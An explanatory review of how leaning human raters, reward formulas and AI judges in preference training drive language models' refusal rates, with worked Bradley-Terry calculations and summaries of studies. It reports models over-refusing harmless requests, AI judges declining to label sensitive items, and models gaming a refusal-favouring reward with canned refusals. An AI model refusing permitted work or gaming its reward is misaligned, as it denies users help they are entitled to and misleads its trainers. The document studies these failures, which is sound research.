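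The starting model's own tilt also carries through to the final model, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out. With 60% of labels favouring refusal and β = 1, a model that initially refuses 20% of the time ends at 27%, while one that initially refuses 80% of the time ends at 86%. A model that starts with no chance of refusing will never learn to refuse, whatever the rewards. Two developers could therefore train on identical labels and release models with very different refusal rates.

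### The general result

Real answers vary in quality, so a request doesn't come with just two scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a result that covers this case. For any behaviour that an answer either shows or does not show,

change in frequency = covariance(behaviour, e^(β × reward)) / average of e^(β × reward)

where the covariance and the average are over the starting model's answers to the request. Since the denominator is always positive, optimisation makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with the exponentiated reward. The same analysis yields a penalty on the reward that would cancel the increase.

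The paper's experiments test only sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt containing such a belief, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then used best-of-N selection, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the highest-scoring one. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher and less common on the others.

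Applying the theorem to refusal is an inference. It is fairly safe for the direction of the effect, because the proof doesn't depend on what the behaviour is. The size is harder to infer, because refusals tend to resemble one another while compliant answers differ widely in quality, and the exponential gives most weight to the highest scores. The size also depends on the method of selection. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers, so if every refusal scored even slightly above every compliant answer, a model that refuses 20% of the time would return a refusal 89% of the time with N = 10.

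### Which requests and which labels matter most

For refusal, the change given by the theorem is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the starting refusal rate. This factor is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%, so weak optimisation has the most effect on requests the model initially refused about half the time. At β = 1 and a gap of 0.405, a refusal rate of 50% rises to 60%, while a rate of 1% rises only to 1.5%.

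Harder optimisation changes which requests are affected most. At β = 10, a lean toward refusing has its largest effect on requests that the model usually answered, raising their refusal rate from about 12% to 88%. Even a 1% refusal rate rises to 37%. A lean of the same size toward permitting has the reverse effect, lowering refusal from 88% to 12%.

With weak optimisation, the average scores are enough to predict the change, which is roughly β × p(1 − p) × the reward gap. Shapira and colleagues also show that, if the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, this gap equals the average of ln[P/(1 − P)] over only the pairs that compare a refusal with a compliant answer. A developer with a million labels may therefore have only a few thousand that determine how often the model refuses. In practice, other pairs have some influence, because a reward model that learns to favour hedged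 answers over direct ones may also score refusals higher.

The average log-odds can favour answering even when refusals win most of the labels, because a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones. Suppose that for nine in ten of a model's answers to some request, 60% of raters prefer a refusal, but for the other one in ten, 99% prefer the answer. Refusals win 54% of the labels overall. The average log-odds of preferring refusal, however, is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 = −0.09, so the reward gap favours answering. At β = 1, the model's refusal rate falls from 20% to about 2%, because training shifts it toward the answers that 99% of raters prefer.

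Strong dislikes have a weaker effect. Suppose instead that for nine in ten answers, 60% of raters prefer the answer to a refusal, but 99% prefer a refusal to the tenth because it contains something dangerous. The average gap favours refusing by 0.09, but at β = 1 the refusal rate still falls from 20% to 16%. Training can suppress the dangerous answer and keep the others if the reward model can distinguish between them.

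A lean toward refusal can similarly lead a model to partially comply more often. A model might start out giving full answers 60% of the time, refusing 20% of the time and partially complying 20% of the time. If 60% of raters prefer a refusal to a full answer, and 60% prefer partial compliance to a refusal, the Bradley-Terry scores are 0 for full answers, 0.405 for refusals and 0.81 for partial compliance. At β = 10, the trained model partially complies 98% of the time and refuses less than 2% of the time. If the raters had compared only full answers and refusals, the trained model would mostly refuse.

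### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

So far each request has had its own reward gap, but what a model learns from one request also changes how it treats others that look similar. Suppose raters choose the refusal in 95% of pairs on harmful requests and in 20% on similarly worded harmless ones. A reward model that can't distinguish the two kinds, and sees equal numbers of each, will predict that raters choose the refusal 57.5% of the time for both. At β = 10, a chatbot that initially refused 20% of both kinds would then refuse 84% of both, even though raters preferred an answer in 80% of pairs on the harmless requests.

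The chatbot's own training can spread refusal in the same way. Each training example slightly changes the model's parameters, which also affects its responses to other prompts that depend on those parameters in a similar way. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in small open models that learned by imitation from 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with safe responses. The overlap between toxic prompts and harmless prompts that only sound toxic was high throughout training. As the models learned to refuse toxic prompts, their refusal rate on the harmless ones rose to more than 20%. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing an ordinary question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% partway through training.

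Including harmless prompts with correct labels may not fully prevent this. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that training on harmful prompts pushes Llama 2's parameters in a few shared directions, so the prompts' effects add up. Those directions were closer to the change that would make the model refuse a harmless look-alike prompt than to the change that would make it answer. They prove that when this imbalance is large enough, a small training step on harmful prompts makes the model more likely to refuse the look-alike relative to answering it. Training steps on the look-alike itself have the opposite effect, so the outcome depends on the mix of examples.

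*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. They had GPT-4o remove the harm from harmful training prompts while keeping everything else. For example, a request for the steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. A version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed refused 3.6% of these harmless rewrites. After fine-tuning on refusals alone, it refused all of them, and with 80% of the training weight on benign examples, it still refused 71%. The model refused less often when the rewrites were less like the harmful originals. With the loosest paraphrases, which dropped some of the original details, the 71% fell to 45%.

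Refusal spread less under reinforcement learning than under imitation training. When Xue and colleagues trained the same model with a rule-based reward, along with ordinary instructions, its refusal rate on the hard subset of OR-Bench rose from 17% to 98%, but it still answered every grade-school mathematics problem. After imitation training on the same kinds of data, it also refused 96% of the mathematics problems. These figures come from searching for refusal phrases, which can overcount refusals, and the models are small and old by current standards. But overcounting is unlikely to explain a difference between 0% and 96% on the same problems.

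The wording of the refusals may also contribute. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates training responses into the statement of refusal and the reasons for it, and finds that formulaic openings, even those without an explicit refusal, can make a model more sensitive to superficial cues. Stock phrases are common in safety data, so a model may learn to link a few alarming words to a few standard openings without learning much about what makes a request dangerous.

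In these experiments, models trained to refuse prompts that deserved refusal also came to refuse harmless ones. Over-refusal therefore doesn't require a lean in the labels, and perfectly calibrated raters would not eliminate it. A cautious pool of raters would probably make it worse, because it adds refusals on borderline requests, which resemble harmless requests more closely than clearly harmful ones do. By the same reasoning, a permissive pool's labels on borderline requests could weaken refusals of harmful requests, but these studies trained models to refuse and did not test the reverse.

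### Where real training departs from the formulas

The calculations assume unlimited labels, a reward model that fits them perfectly and optimisation that runs to completion. With limited labels, β magnifies random error along with the lean. If only 50 labels apply to the request in the main example, the estimated gap is 0.405 give or take 0.29. At β = 10, that range corresponds to final refusal rates from 45% to 99.6%. A high refusal rate on one narrow topic may therefore result from an unlucky sample, and a developer would need to check whether the same lean appears across many topics before blaming the raters.

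Reward models also make errors of their own. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a book on training from human feedback, Lambert distinguishes a reward model's failure to represent people's preferences from its overfitting to the labels it has. Optimising a chatbot hard against the reward model exploits both errors, so the score keeps rising after the quality of the answers has begun to fall. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a chatbot against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, the chatbot's gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. This test would not reveal a lean shared by both halves, since both reward models would learn it.

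Sometimes no set of scores can fit the labels. Raters may prefer A to B and B to C but C to A, perhaps because each comparison draws attention to a different feature. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with inconsistent preferences in which the average log-odds favour one kind of answer by 0.32 while the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores favour the other by 0.07. A small lean in the labels therefore doesn't reliably predict which way the model will move, although a large lean does.

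Developers often stop training well before the model reaches the ideal solution, which leaves it closer to its starting point than the formula predicts. Many also rescale the rewards, and doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β. The published penalty settings therefore show that strong amplification is possible, but they don't give any particular model's refusal rate.

Mixing data from different pools usually dilutes a lean. If three quarters of the labels on a request come from a pool that favours refusing 60% of the time and the rest from one that favours it 40% of the time, the combined figure is 55%. At β = 10, the model in the example then refuses 65% of the time instead of 94%. Demonstrations and rule-based rewards can also raise or lower the rate. Lambert argues that blaming training methods for the needless refusals of 2023 models such as Llama 2 is inaccurate, because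 the developers' data guidelines also set the balance they wanted between safety and other abilities. Where those guidelines asked for caution, raters with no lean relative to the policy would still have produced a cautious model by following them.

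## What happened when models were trained on leaning feedback?

Models trained on feedback that leaned toward refusal or toward compliance have come to lean the same way. In most of these experiments, though, the researchers changed the mix of prompts or answers, or wrote a reward formula that favoured refusing, and very few changed who did the rating.

### OpenAI's three chatbots

The most direct evidence is still a 2024 study by Mu and colleagues at OpenAI, although its models are now several generations old. They trained three versions of a chatbot about the size of GPT-4. The first learned only from helpfulness data, which contained no unsafe requests. The second learned from the same data plus human safety labels. For the third, the researchers replaced the human safety labels with written rules that adjusted the helpfulness score.

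The safety annotators knew the policies and had spent several months labelling similar prompts. For each of about 5,900 training prompts, they sampled four answers from a model and rated each from 1 to 7. If the policy called for a firm refusal, an answer with a short apology and a plain refusal earned a 7, a wordy refusal earned less, and an answer with disallowed content earned a 1. The annotators also had to vary the four scores as much as they could and choose or write an ideal answer. The researchers then turned the ratings into preference pairs.

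The rules needed much less human work. A language model answered between 13 and 18 yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it apologised, criticised the user or contained disallowed content. A simple formula combined its answers into a reward, with weights chosen to rank responses in the order the policy required. The researchers labelled only 518 responses by hand, to tune the questions.

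Members of the research team then judged the three chatbots' answers without knowing which chatbot had written which.

| Training data | Responses free of unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness plus human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The chatbot trained on human safety labels refused 15.3% of harmless requests, about eight times as many as the helpfulness-only version and five times as many as the version trained with rules. In one published example, it refused to discuss the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball.

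The middle column understates the safety differences among the three versions because it counts all responses, and most of the prompts were harmless. On 790 unsafe prompts from real chat logs, the helpfulness-only version produced unsafe content 30.7% of the time, the version with rules 4.0% and the version with human labels 0.2%. The human labels therefore made the model somewhat safer than the rules did, but they also led to many more needless refusals.

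### The chatbot that refused everything

Those results come from OpenAI's second attempt at using the human labels. The first chatbot trained on them refused every harmless prompt in the test set and therefore got a perfect safety score.

Mu and colleagues traced the problem to the answers that the annotators had collected. The instructions asked for diverse answers to each prompt but did not say how often the answers to a harmless prompt should include a refusal as a bad example. Only a third of the harmless prompts had one. The training set contained 2,679 prompts that called for a firm refusal and the same number that called for an answer, so refusals were good examples about three times as often as they were bad ones.

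The lean came from missing comparisons. Every rating could have been correct under the policy, and an auditor who checked them one by one would have found nothing wrong.

The safety data made up 1% of the reward model's training set, but it probably supplied nearly everything the model learned about refusing, because the other 99% contained no unsafe requests. Refusals won three in four of the safety comparisons, so a reward model that ignored the request would have scored them ln 3, or about 1.1 points, higher on every prompt. The actual reward model did better, giving refusals and helpful answers almost the same average score on harmless prompts.

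That was still enough to make the chatbot far less useful, because it refused harmless prompts too. A likely explanation is that refusing raised the reward on harmful prompts and barely lowered it on harmless ones, so reinforcement learning did little to discourage unnecessary refusals.

To repair the data, the researchers replaced one less-than-ideal answer to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a handwritten list of about 50. The next chatbot, which is the one in the table, no longer refused everything.

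The reason that chatbot still refused 15.3% of harmless requests is less clear. The annotators may have leaned toward refusing. They marked 54% of the training prompts as calling for some kind of refusal, while an automatic labeller marked 51%, and on the held-out prompts the figures were 64% and 57%. But neither set of labels is known to be correct, so the automatic labeller may instead have marked too few. The human-label version also learned from different demonstrations than the version with rules, and 50 stock refusals may not have covered all the ways a chatbot can decline.

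The annotators' preference for replies with a US suicide hotline number departs more clearly from what the developer wanted, though it concerns what a reply contains more than whether the model refuses. Correcting it requires relabelling or new data if the feedback comes from human labels, or changing the reward for replies that list resources if it comes from rules.

Rules also helped when the reward model was already too cautious. In tests on a smaller chatbot, adding the rules to the reward model trained on human labels cut over-refusal by about 16 percentage points. Adding them to a reward model trained on outdated safety data cut over-refusal by about 10 points and also made the chatbot safer. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* says the company has used such rules since GPT-4 launched.

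### Refusals as bad examples

Some developers now include the missing comparisons from the start. For the reward model behind *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia prompted a model to refuse safe requests and used those refusals as the rejected answers. For harmful requests, the rejected answers were unsafe ones.

Including refusals in the harmless training pairs does not always make much difference. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, applied direct preference optimisation to models that handle Arabic, using 10,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful pairs. Each harmless pair compared two helpful answers in one version of the data, and a helpful answer with a refusal in the other. Across the four models for which they could compare the two versions, the refusal rate on harmless prompts was a median of 0.4 points lower with the second version.

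The difference from OpenAI's experience may lie in the prompts. OpenAI's harmless prompts included many that touched on dangerous subjects, while Zbib and colleagues took theirs from a general collection of Arabic preference data. Training a model not to refuse requests it would have answered anyway changes little. Their results also varied widely between runs. Two runs of Llama 3 on the first version of the data, with the examples in a different order, refused 29.5% and 74.8% of harmless prompts. A difference of a few points between single runs is therefore weak evidence.

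### How much safety data, and of what kind?

According to *RISA* (2026), the 2023 study *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* found that adding a small number of safety demonstrations made models safer, but adding too many made them refuse safe prompts.

Zbib and colleagues trained five models by imitation on refusals alone. Three were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, or 320 examples, and the other two reached that rate within 30 steps. The researchers then mixed in ordinary helpful answers. The table gives the refusal rate on harmless prompts, followed by the rate on harmful ones.

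| Model | Before training | 30% refusals in the data | 5% refusals in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6% / 79.6% | 35.9% / 95.5% | 26.1% / 93.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.3% / 69.9% | 30.6% / 96.0% | 18.8% / 92.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 9.5% / 71.1% | 35.3% / 96.3% | 22.6% / 92.0% |
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4% / 86.2% | 28.1% / 94.7% | 17.7% / 92.4% |
| Fanar 9B | 28.8% / 74.7% | 14.9% / 88.2% (25% refusals) | 8.6% / 79.0% |

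In signal detection terms, all five models had a sensitivity (d') between 2.0 and 2.4 at both ends of the sweep. The criterion (c) was 0.2 to 0.4 lower with the larger share of refusals, meaning the models were more cautious. So changing the mix changed how readily the models refused, but didn't make them much better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Zbib and colleagues caution that the runs also differed in how much training each model received, so the mix may not account for the whole difference.

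Harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones can do more. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for manipulative political persuasion while still answering factual questions about politics. Training on refusals alone raised the model's refusal rate on the targeted requests from 9.5% to 84.8%, but it also raised the rate on XSTest's safe prompts from 2% to 74%.

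They then wrote harmless counterparts to the harmful prompts, on the same subjects but with a different purpose. In a separate comparison, they added about 5,000 of these to some 32,000 refusals. On new pairs of the same kind, the model's refusal rate fell from 32.9% to 4.2% on the harmless prompts, but only from 91.9% to 87.7% on the harmful ones. The model had become better at telling the two apart (d' rose from 1.8 to 2.9) and less cautious overall (c shifted from −0.5 to 0.3).

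Xue and colleagues found similar results. When they kept the harmful training data fixed, models trained with a general set of harmless instructions refused far too much, while models trained with harmless prompts that borrowed the wording of the harmful ones struck a much better balance. López-Ávila and colleagues tested only political persuasion in these experiments, and they generated their test pairs by the same method as their training pairs, so the test pairs may be tidier than real users' borderline questions.

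The source of the harmless answers mattered too. In one comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues replaced another model's answers with checked answers from Qwen3-8B itself to nearly the same prompts. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, while safety worsened modestly. Both sets of answers complied with the requests, so a developer who checked only whether the labels favoured answering would have expected no difference.

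Balanced data can still produce a more cautious model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training on harmful, ambiguous and harmless tasks, which made up a fixed 5% of the training mix. After reinforcement learning, the model specialising in safety refused harmful requests 8.3% more often, in relative terms, but complied with harmless ones 10.5% less often. A later stage of training recovered most of that loss. In earlier trials, the developers increased this model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the data or the method, and over-refusal fell by 48.7% while performance on harmful requests got 3.1% worse. A small model may be unable to learn the distinction between harmful and harmless requests even when the data contains it.

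### Training toward answering

Most of this work pushes models toward refusing, and those refusals can spread to harmless prompts. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines the opposite effect, which occurs when a model learns to answer prompts it had initially treated with caution. Training Llama 3.1 8B to give ordinary answers to specially rewritten instructions weakened its refusal of harmful requests, even though the training was meant to be benign.

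As a control, the researchers kept the rewritten instructions but made refusals the target, and harmful prompts then succeeded in none of 520 attempts. Since the instructions were the same, the damage came from the direction of the training signal. But a model that refuses everything would also score zero, so the control does not show that the model learned good judgement from the refusal targets.

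The finding makes it more plausible that a permissive rater pool could weaken a model's refusals of clearly dangerous requests, although the training used chosen target answers rather than rater feedback.

Preference training can also weaken refusals without anyone intending it. In experiments by Zbib and colleagues, direct preference optimisation lowered the smaller Qwen model's refusal rate from 22.6% to 17.9% on harmless prompts, but also from 92.8% to 86.1% on harmful ones. A lost refusal does not always lead to a dangerous answer. Human annotators examined 44 responses to harmful prompts, from various models in the study, that did not effectively refuse. They judged 25 harmful, 9 partly harmful, and the other 10 confused, irrelevant or safe.

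### A reward that favoured refusing

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced raters with a formula that had a built-in lean. They trained models of 2 billion to 32 billion parameters that answer questions about images. The formula awarded points according to whether the request was risky, harmless or ambiguous. A second formula reversed the lean on ambiguous requests.

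| Type of request | Cautious formula: refuse / answer | Revised formula: refuse / answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 / −3.0 | +2.0 / −2.5 |
| Harmless | −1.5 / +1.5 | −1.5 / +1.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 / +0.5 | −0.2 / +0.5 |

The cautious formula made blanket refusal a good strategy. One of the training sets had 401 harmless, 245 risky and 260 ambiguous requests. On that set, a model that always refused would have averaged 0.72 points per request, while one that always answered would have averaged about zero. Under the revised formula, always answering would have scored slightly higher than always refusing.

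A larger model then judged how often the trained models gamed the reward, which included refusing needlessly, giving canned refusals and ignoring the question. With the cautious formula and ambiguous requests included, the rate was 48.1% for the smallest model and 39.3% for the next size up. With the revised formula, the rates were 30.6% and 19.9%.

Most of the improvement probably came from something other than the reversal on ambiguous requests. Yao and colleagues also trained and tested models without any ambiguous requests, so the reversal could not have had an effect. The smallest model's rate still fell by 17.1 points, from 42.6% to 25.5%, compared with 17.5 points when ambiguous requests were included. The next largest model's rate fell by 16.6 points without ambiguous requests and 19.4 points with them.

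The revised formula also halved the points for refusing or answering and added up to 3 points for using the same words as a reference answer. For harmless and ambiguous requests, the reference was an actual answer, so a canned refusal would have earned few of those points. This word-matching bonus was large enough to outweigh the remaining 0.35-point difference between answering and refusing an ambiguous request. The experiment shows that a reward with a built-in preference for refusal can produce a badly behaved model, but not how much the +2.0 for refusing ambiguous requests contributed.

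Larger models were less prone to the problem but still had it. At 32 billion parameters, with no ambiguous requests, the cautious formula produced gaming in 18.3% of responses. The judge still rated 54.9% of that model's responses worse than those it gave before reinforcement learning.

The training algorithm also affected how models responded to the same lean. In a separate stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for an approximate match and −1 for almost anything else, whatever the request. Among models with 8 billion parameters, the share of responses that gamed the reward ranged from 45.5% to about two thirds, depending on which of three reinforcement learning algorithms was used.

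### Ratings from one group at a time

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, varied the raters. They recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five chatbot responses on five qualities, for 27,375 ratings in all. All the prompts concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety training, so many were offensive.

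The researchers then fine-tuned seven open models on ratings from one group at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. On a scale from 0 to 100, models trained on women's ratings were 3.4 points less toxic than models trained on men's ratings. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 points higher than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings.

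In each comparison, the model trained on the more lenient group's ratings scored worse. Men were less likely than women to call a response toxic, and the model trained on their ratings was more toxic. Conservative and Black participants rated the responses as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did, respectively, and models trained on their ratings showed less emotional awareness. This makes sense if training on lenient ratings changes a model less.

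The differences between raters were modest. The reported 18% gap between men and women in toxicity ratings is a difference in odds, so if a woman had an even chance of giving a response one of the higher toxicity ratings, a comparable man would have a 45% chance. That gap was enough to produce a measurable difference between the trained models.

How the ratings were handled had larger effects. Training on every individual rating lowered toxicity by 24.2 points, while training on the majority's verdict lowered it by 15.8. That difference was more than twice the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. When the five-point scale was reduced to a binary one, toxicity fell by only 19.8 points. Training only on responses that all raters agreed on lowered it by just 3.9 points, partly because raters disagreed on 85% of responses, which left little data.

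Averaging the ratings of each response improved results by 22.9 points, while taking the first rater's score improved them by only 14.6. Both methods leave one rating per response, so the amount of data does not fully explain the results. Averaging also cancels some of the noise and preserves information about how strongly raters felt.

Ali and colleagues fine-tuned models only for toxicity and emotional awareness, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so their study does not show how the feedback affects refusal. A model can become less toxic by declining a hostile question, which raises its refusal rate, or by answering it politely, which lowers it. Women in the study were stricter about offensive language, but that does not mean they would have preferred a refusal to a civil answer.

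### Which experiments isolate the raters?

None of these studies changes only the raters' judgements and then measures refusal on both harmful and harmless requests, as an experiment isolating rater lean would.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Did they measure refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues, before and after the repair | Which answers accompanied harmless prompts | Yes |
| Mu and colleagues, human labels against rules | Labels, demonstrations and reward together | Yes |
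| Zbib and colleagues | Share of refusals, and type of preference pair | Yes |
| López-Ávila and colleagues | Type and source of harmless examples | Yes |
| *Safety Offset Learning* | Target answers for the same instructions | Yes |
| Yao and colleagues | Reward formula | Yes, within a broader measure |
| Ali and colleagues | Which group supplied the ratings | No |

In the missing experiment, two pools of raters with known leans would label the same pairs, each containing a refusal and an answer. Researchers would then train separate copies of one model on each pool's labels, with several runs per pool because the Arabic results varied so much between runs. Ali and colleagues come closest to this in their use of raters, and *Safety Offset Learning* comes closest to changing only the direction of the feedback.

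Researchers could run a cheaper version of this experiment without new raters by taking an existing set of such pairs, flipping a chosen share of the labels toward refusal or toward answering, and repeating the training at several optimisation strengths. This would directly test the prediction that a 60–40 split can become near-universal refusal.

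## Do AI judges that replace human raters lean too?

AI judges, language models used in place of human raters, also lean, but not all in the same direction. In the most direct comparison, two judges penalized refusals less than human voters did. Other judges approve unsafe answers that people flag. Rewording the instructions can also make one judge noticeably stricter.

Models now do much of the labelling. In 2022, *Constitutional AI* replaced people's judgements of harm with a model's, and Ko, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models*, call training on AI feedback one of the most widely adopted alignment methods. Lyu and Rahmani (2026) point out in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* that OpenAI's rule-based rewards, deliberative alignment and 2025 safe-completion training all rely on a prompted model to decide whether an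 answer satisfies a rule. Developers seldom publish what share of their labels comes from models, but models cost less than human raters. Kireyev labelled refusals for about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, and Al Hasan and Biswas used about 14.3 million judge labels in a single audit.

A developer who uses one judge for every pair has only one rater. Suppose raters' thresholds vary around the population average with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average threshold of 100 randomly chosen raters will typically be within about 0.05 of the population average, but a single rater's threshold will typically be off by about 0.5, no matter how many labels that rater supplies.

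### Refusals before voters and before judges

Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same 49,938 Chatbot Arena contests that voters judged in the earlier study.

| Type of refusal | Rater | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Voters | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Ethical | GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% |
| Ethical | Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% |
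| Technical | Voters | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Technical | GPT-4o | 27% | 59% | 14% |
| Technical | Llama 3 70B | 24% | 66% | 9% |

The jump from 8% to 31% overstates the lean, because the judges declared far fewer ties than the voters did on every kind of answer. If voters had tied as rarely as GPT-4o and split the extra decisions evenly, ethical refusals would have won about 19% of contests. That leaves a gap of 12 points for GPT-4o, and the same adjustment leaves about 6 points for Llama. For technical refusals, such as having no access to live prices, the adjustment accounts for all of GPT-4o's difference from the voters, and Llama is harsher than the voters were.

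Pasch's regressions, which control for length and other features, show the same pattern. An ethical refusal lowered an answer's win rate by 32 points with voters, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. The figures for technical refusals were 20, 20 and 29. Voters penalised ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both judges penalised technical refusals more.

Both judges still rejected ethical refusals more often than they chose them, so they leaned toward refusals only in comparison with the human voters. Since those voters often preferred unsafe answers to correct refusals, the judges may have been closer to a typical developer's policy. Pasch takes no position on who was right, and suggests that safety training taught the judges to value refusals, though the study could not test this. Both models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with current ones.

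### Strict judges and lenient ones

Most later evidence comes from researchers checking their own judges against people. In these checks, the judge usually decides whether an answer is safe, without comparing it with a refusal. A judge that calls harmless answers unsafe will tend to favour refusals when it has to choose between the two, while one that misses unsafe answers will tend to favour complying.

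In two checks against human labels, almost all of each AI judge's errors went in one direction, but the direction differed between the judges. In *SARSteer* (2025), which covers models that take audio input, the judge flagged 43 of 314 responses that people considered safe and missed only 3 of 186 that they considered unsafe. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini missed 13 of 112 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged only 1 of 88 safe ones. In signal detection terms, the two judges have similar sensitivity (d' of 3.2 and 3.5) but opposite criteria (c of −0.5 and +0.5). These values are rough because neither sample was random.

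A judge can also look accurate while missing every harmful answer. In *PowerBench* (2026), a test of requests that would shift power from some people to others, the majority of human annotators marked 6 of 60 responses harmful. The judge marked none harmful, yet it agreed with the majority on 90% of the responses.

AI judges also differ in how harshly they score. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three judges scored the same chatbot answers for psychological safety, with higher scores meaning safer answers. Gemini's scores averaged 4.56, GPT-5's 4.05 and Claude's 3.67. There are no human ratings to establish which judge was right. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) uses a panel of models to score medical answers for harm. Its most lenient judge had a criterion far from the panel's average, but was also the best at separating critical from minor harms.

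An AI judge's leaning depends as much on what it is asked to rate as on which model does the rating. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, but not for harmlessness. Ko and colleagues found 10,383 pairs in which only the rejected answer was a refusal and 4,398 in which only the chosen one was, so the refusal was rejected in 70% of these pairs. Their refusal detector probably overcounts, since it also labelled 42% of the turns in a large set of ordinary ChatGPT conversations as refusals. Still, direct preference optimisation on UltraFeedback lowered a model's refusal rate on four safety test sets from 71% to 53%, which fits this pattern.

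### Why safety-trained models can be poor labellers

AI judges sometimes fail to rate the material they are given. When Lyu and Rahmani asked Llama 3.3 70B to classify 200 prompts, it answered eight of them with a refusal or a message of support instead of a classification. All eight were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm. Kireyev needed a second model to label risky chats because OpenAI's content filter rejected some of the requests. Lipphardt and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o and Claude Haiku to judge chatbots' content moderation. They had also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it blocked every request, according to a summary by Lantern, a maker of anti-censorship software.

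A developer who drops the items that an AI judge declines to label can distort the dataset even if every remaining label is correct. The lost examples come from the most sensitive topics, where the model most needs to learn what to refuse.

Other judges complete the task but respond to surface wording. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) showed 11 judges two copies of the same answer, one with an apology added at the front, and asked which was safer. The correct verdict is a tie. GPT-4o chose the apologetic copy more often than the plain one, by 83 percentage points, and GPT-4 Turbo did so by 97. Refusals often begin with an apology, so these models had probably learned to associate the two. When the judges compared answers from two different models, adding apologies to one side moved win rates by at most 15 points. A chatbot trained on such labels could still get some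 of the reward for refusing by apologising and then answering.

Slurs can have a similar effect. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven moderation systems on hate speech, using test sentences that included some with a slur in a positive statement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation tool treated slurs as harmful whatever the context, according to the Annenberg School for Communication, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment.

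A third problem arises when the developer's policy differs from the one a judge learned in its own training. Ko and colleagues give the example of a policy that permits information about dangerous substances if it is likely to be available on the web. A standard model given that policy still marked a list of the chemicals in a bomb as harmful.

To measure how AI judges lean, Ko and colleagues assembled 196 pairs of answers, each with one harmful but more helpful answer and one safe but less helpful answer, and counted the helpful one as correct. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 19.4%, so it chose the safe answer about four times in five. They also trained two versions of the same small Llama model. The conventional version scored 30.1%. The other scored 69.9% after they removed refusals from its training data and added refusals as rejected answers.

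The second version is a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions without any safety policy of its own. Anthropic used one in *Constitutional AI* to write and criticise draft answers, and OpenAI used one to grade answers for its rule-based rewards. The aim is a judge that applies whatever policy it is given, strict or permissive.

The 69.9% score is weaker evidence of neutrality than it seems. The harmful answer was correct in every pair, so a judge that always favoured harmful answers would have scored 100%. A fair test would also need pairs in which the stated policy forbids the more helpful answer. Without them, the result shows that removing refusals moved the judge's criterion, but not that the judge became better at following a policy.

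### One model, two ways of labelling

A developer can also keep the same model and give it a narrower task. Lyu and Rahmani had Llama 3.3 70B label answers in two ways. In the first, the model only recorded attributes, such as the topic of a prompt, whether it asked for a specific method, and whether an answer was mainly a refusal. Eight fixed rules then turned these attributes into one of five verdicts. For example, refusing a request for a method on a sensitive topic counted as justified, while refusing an everyday request did not. The answer with the higher verdict won, based on a fixed ranking from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance.

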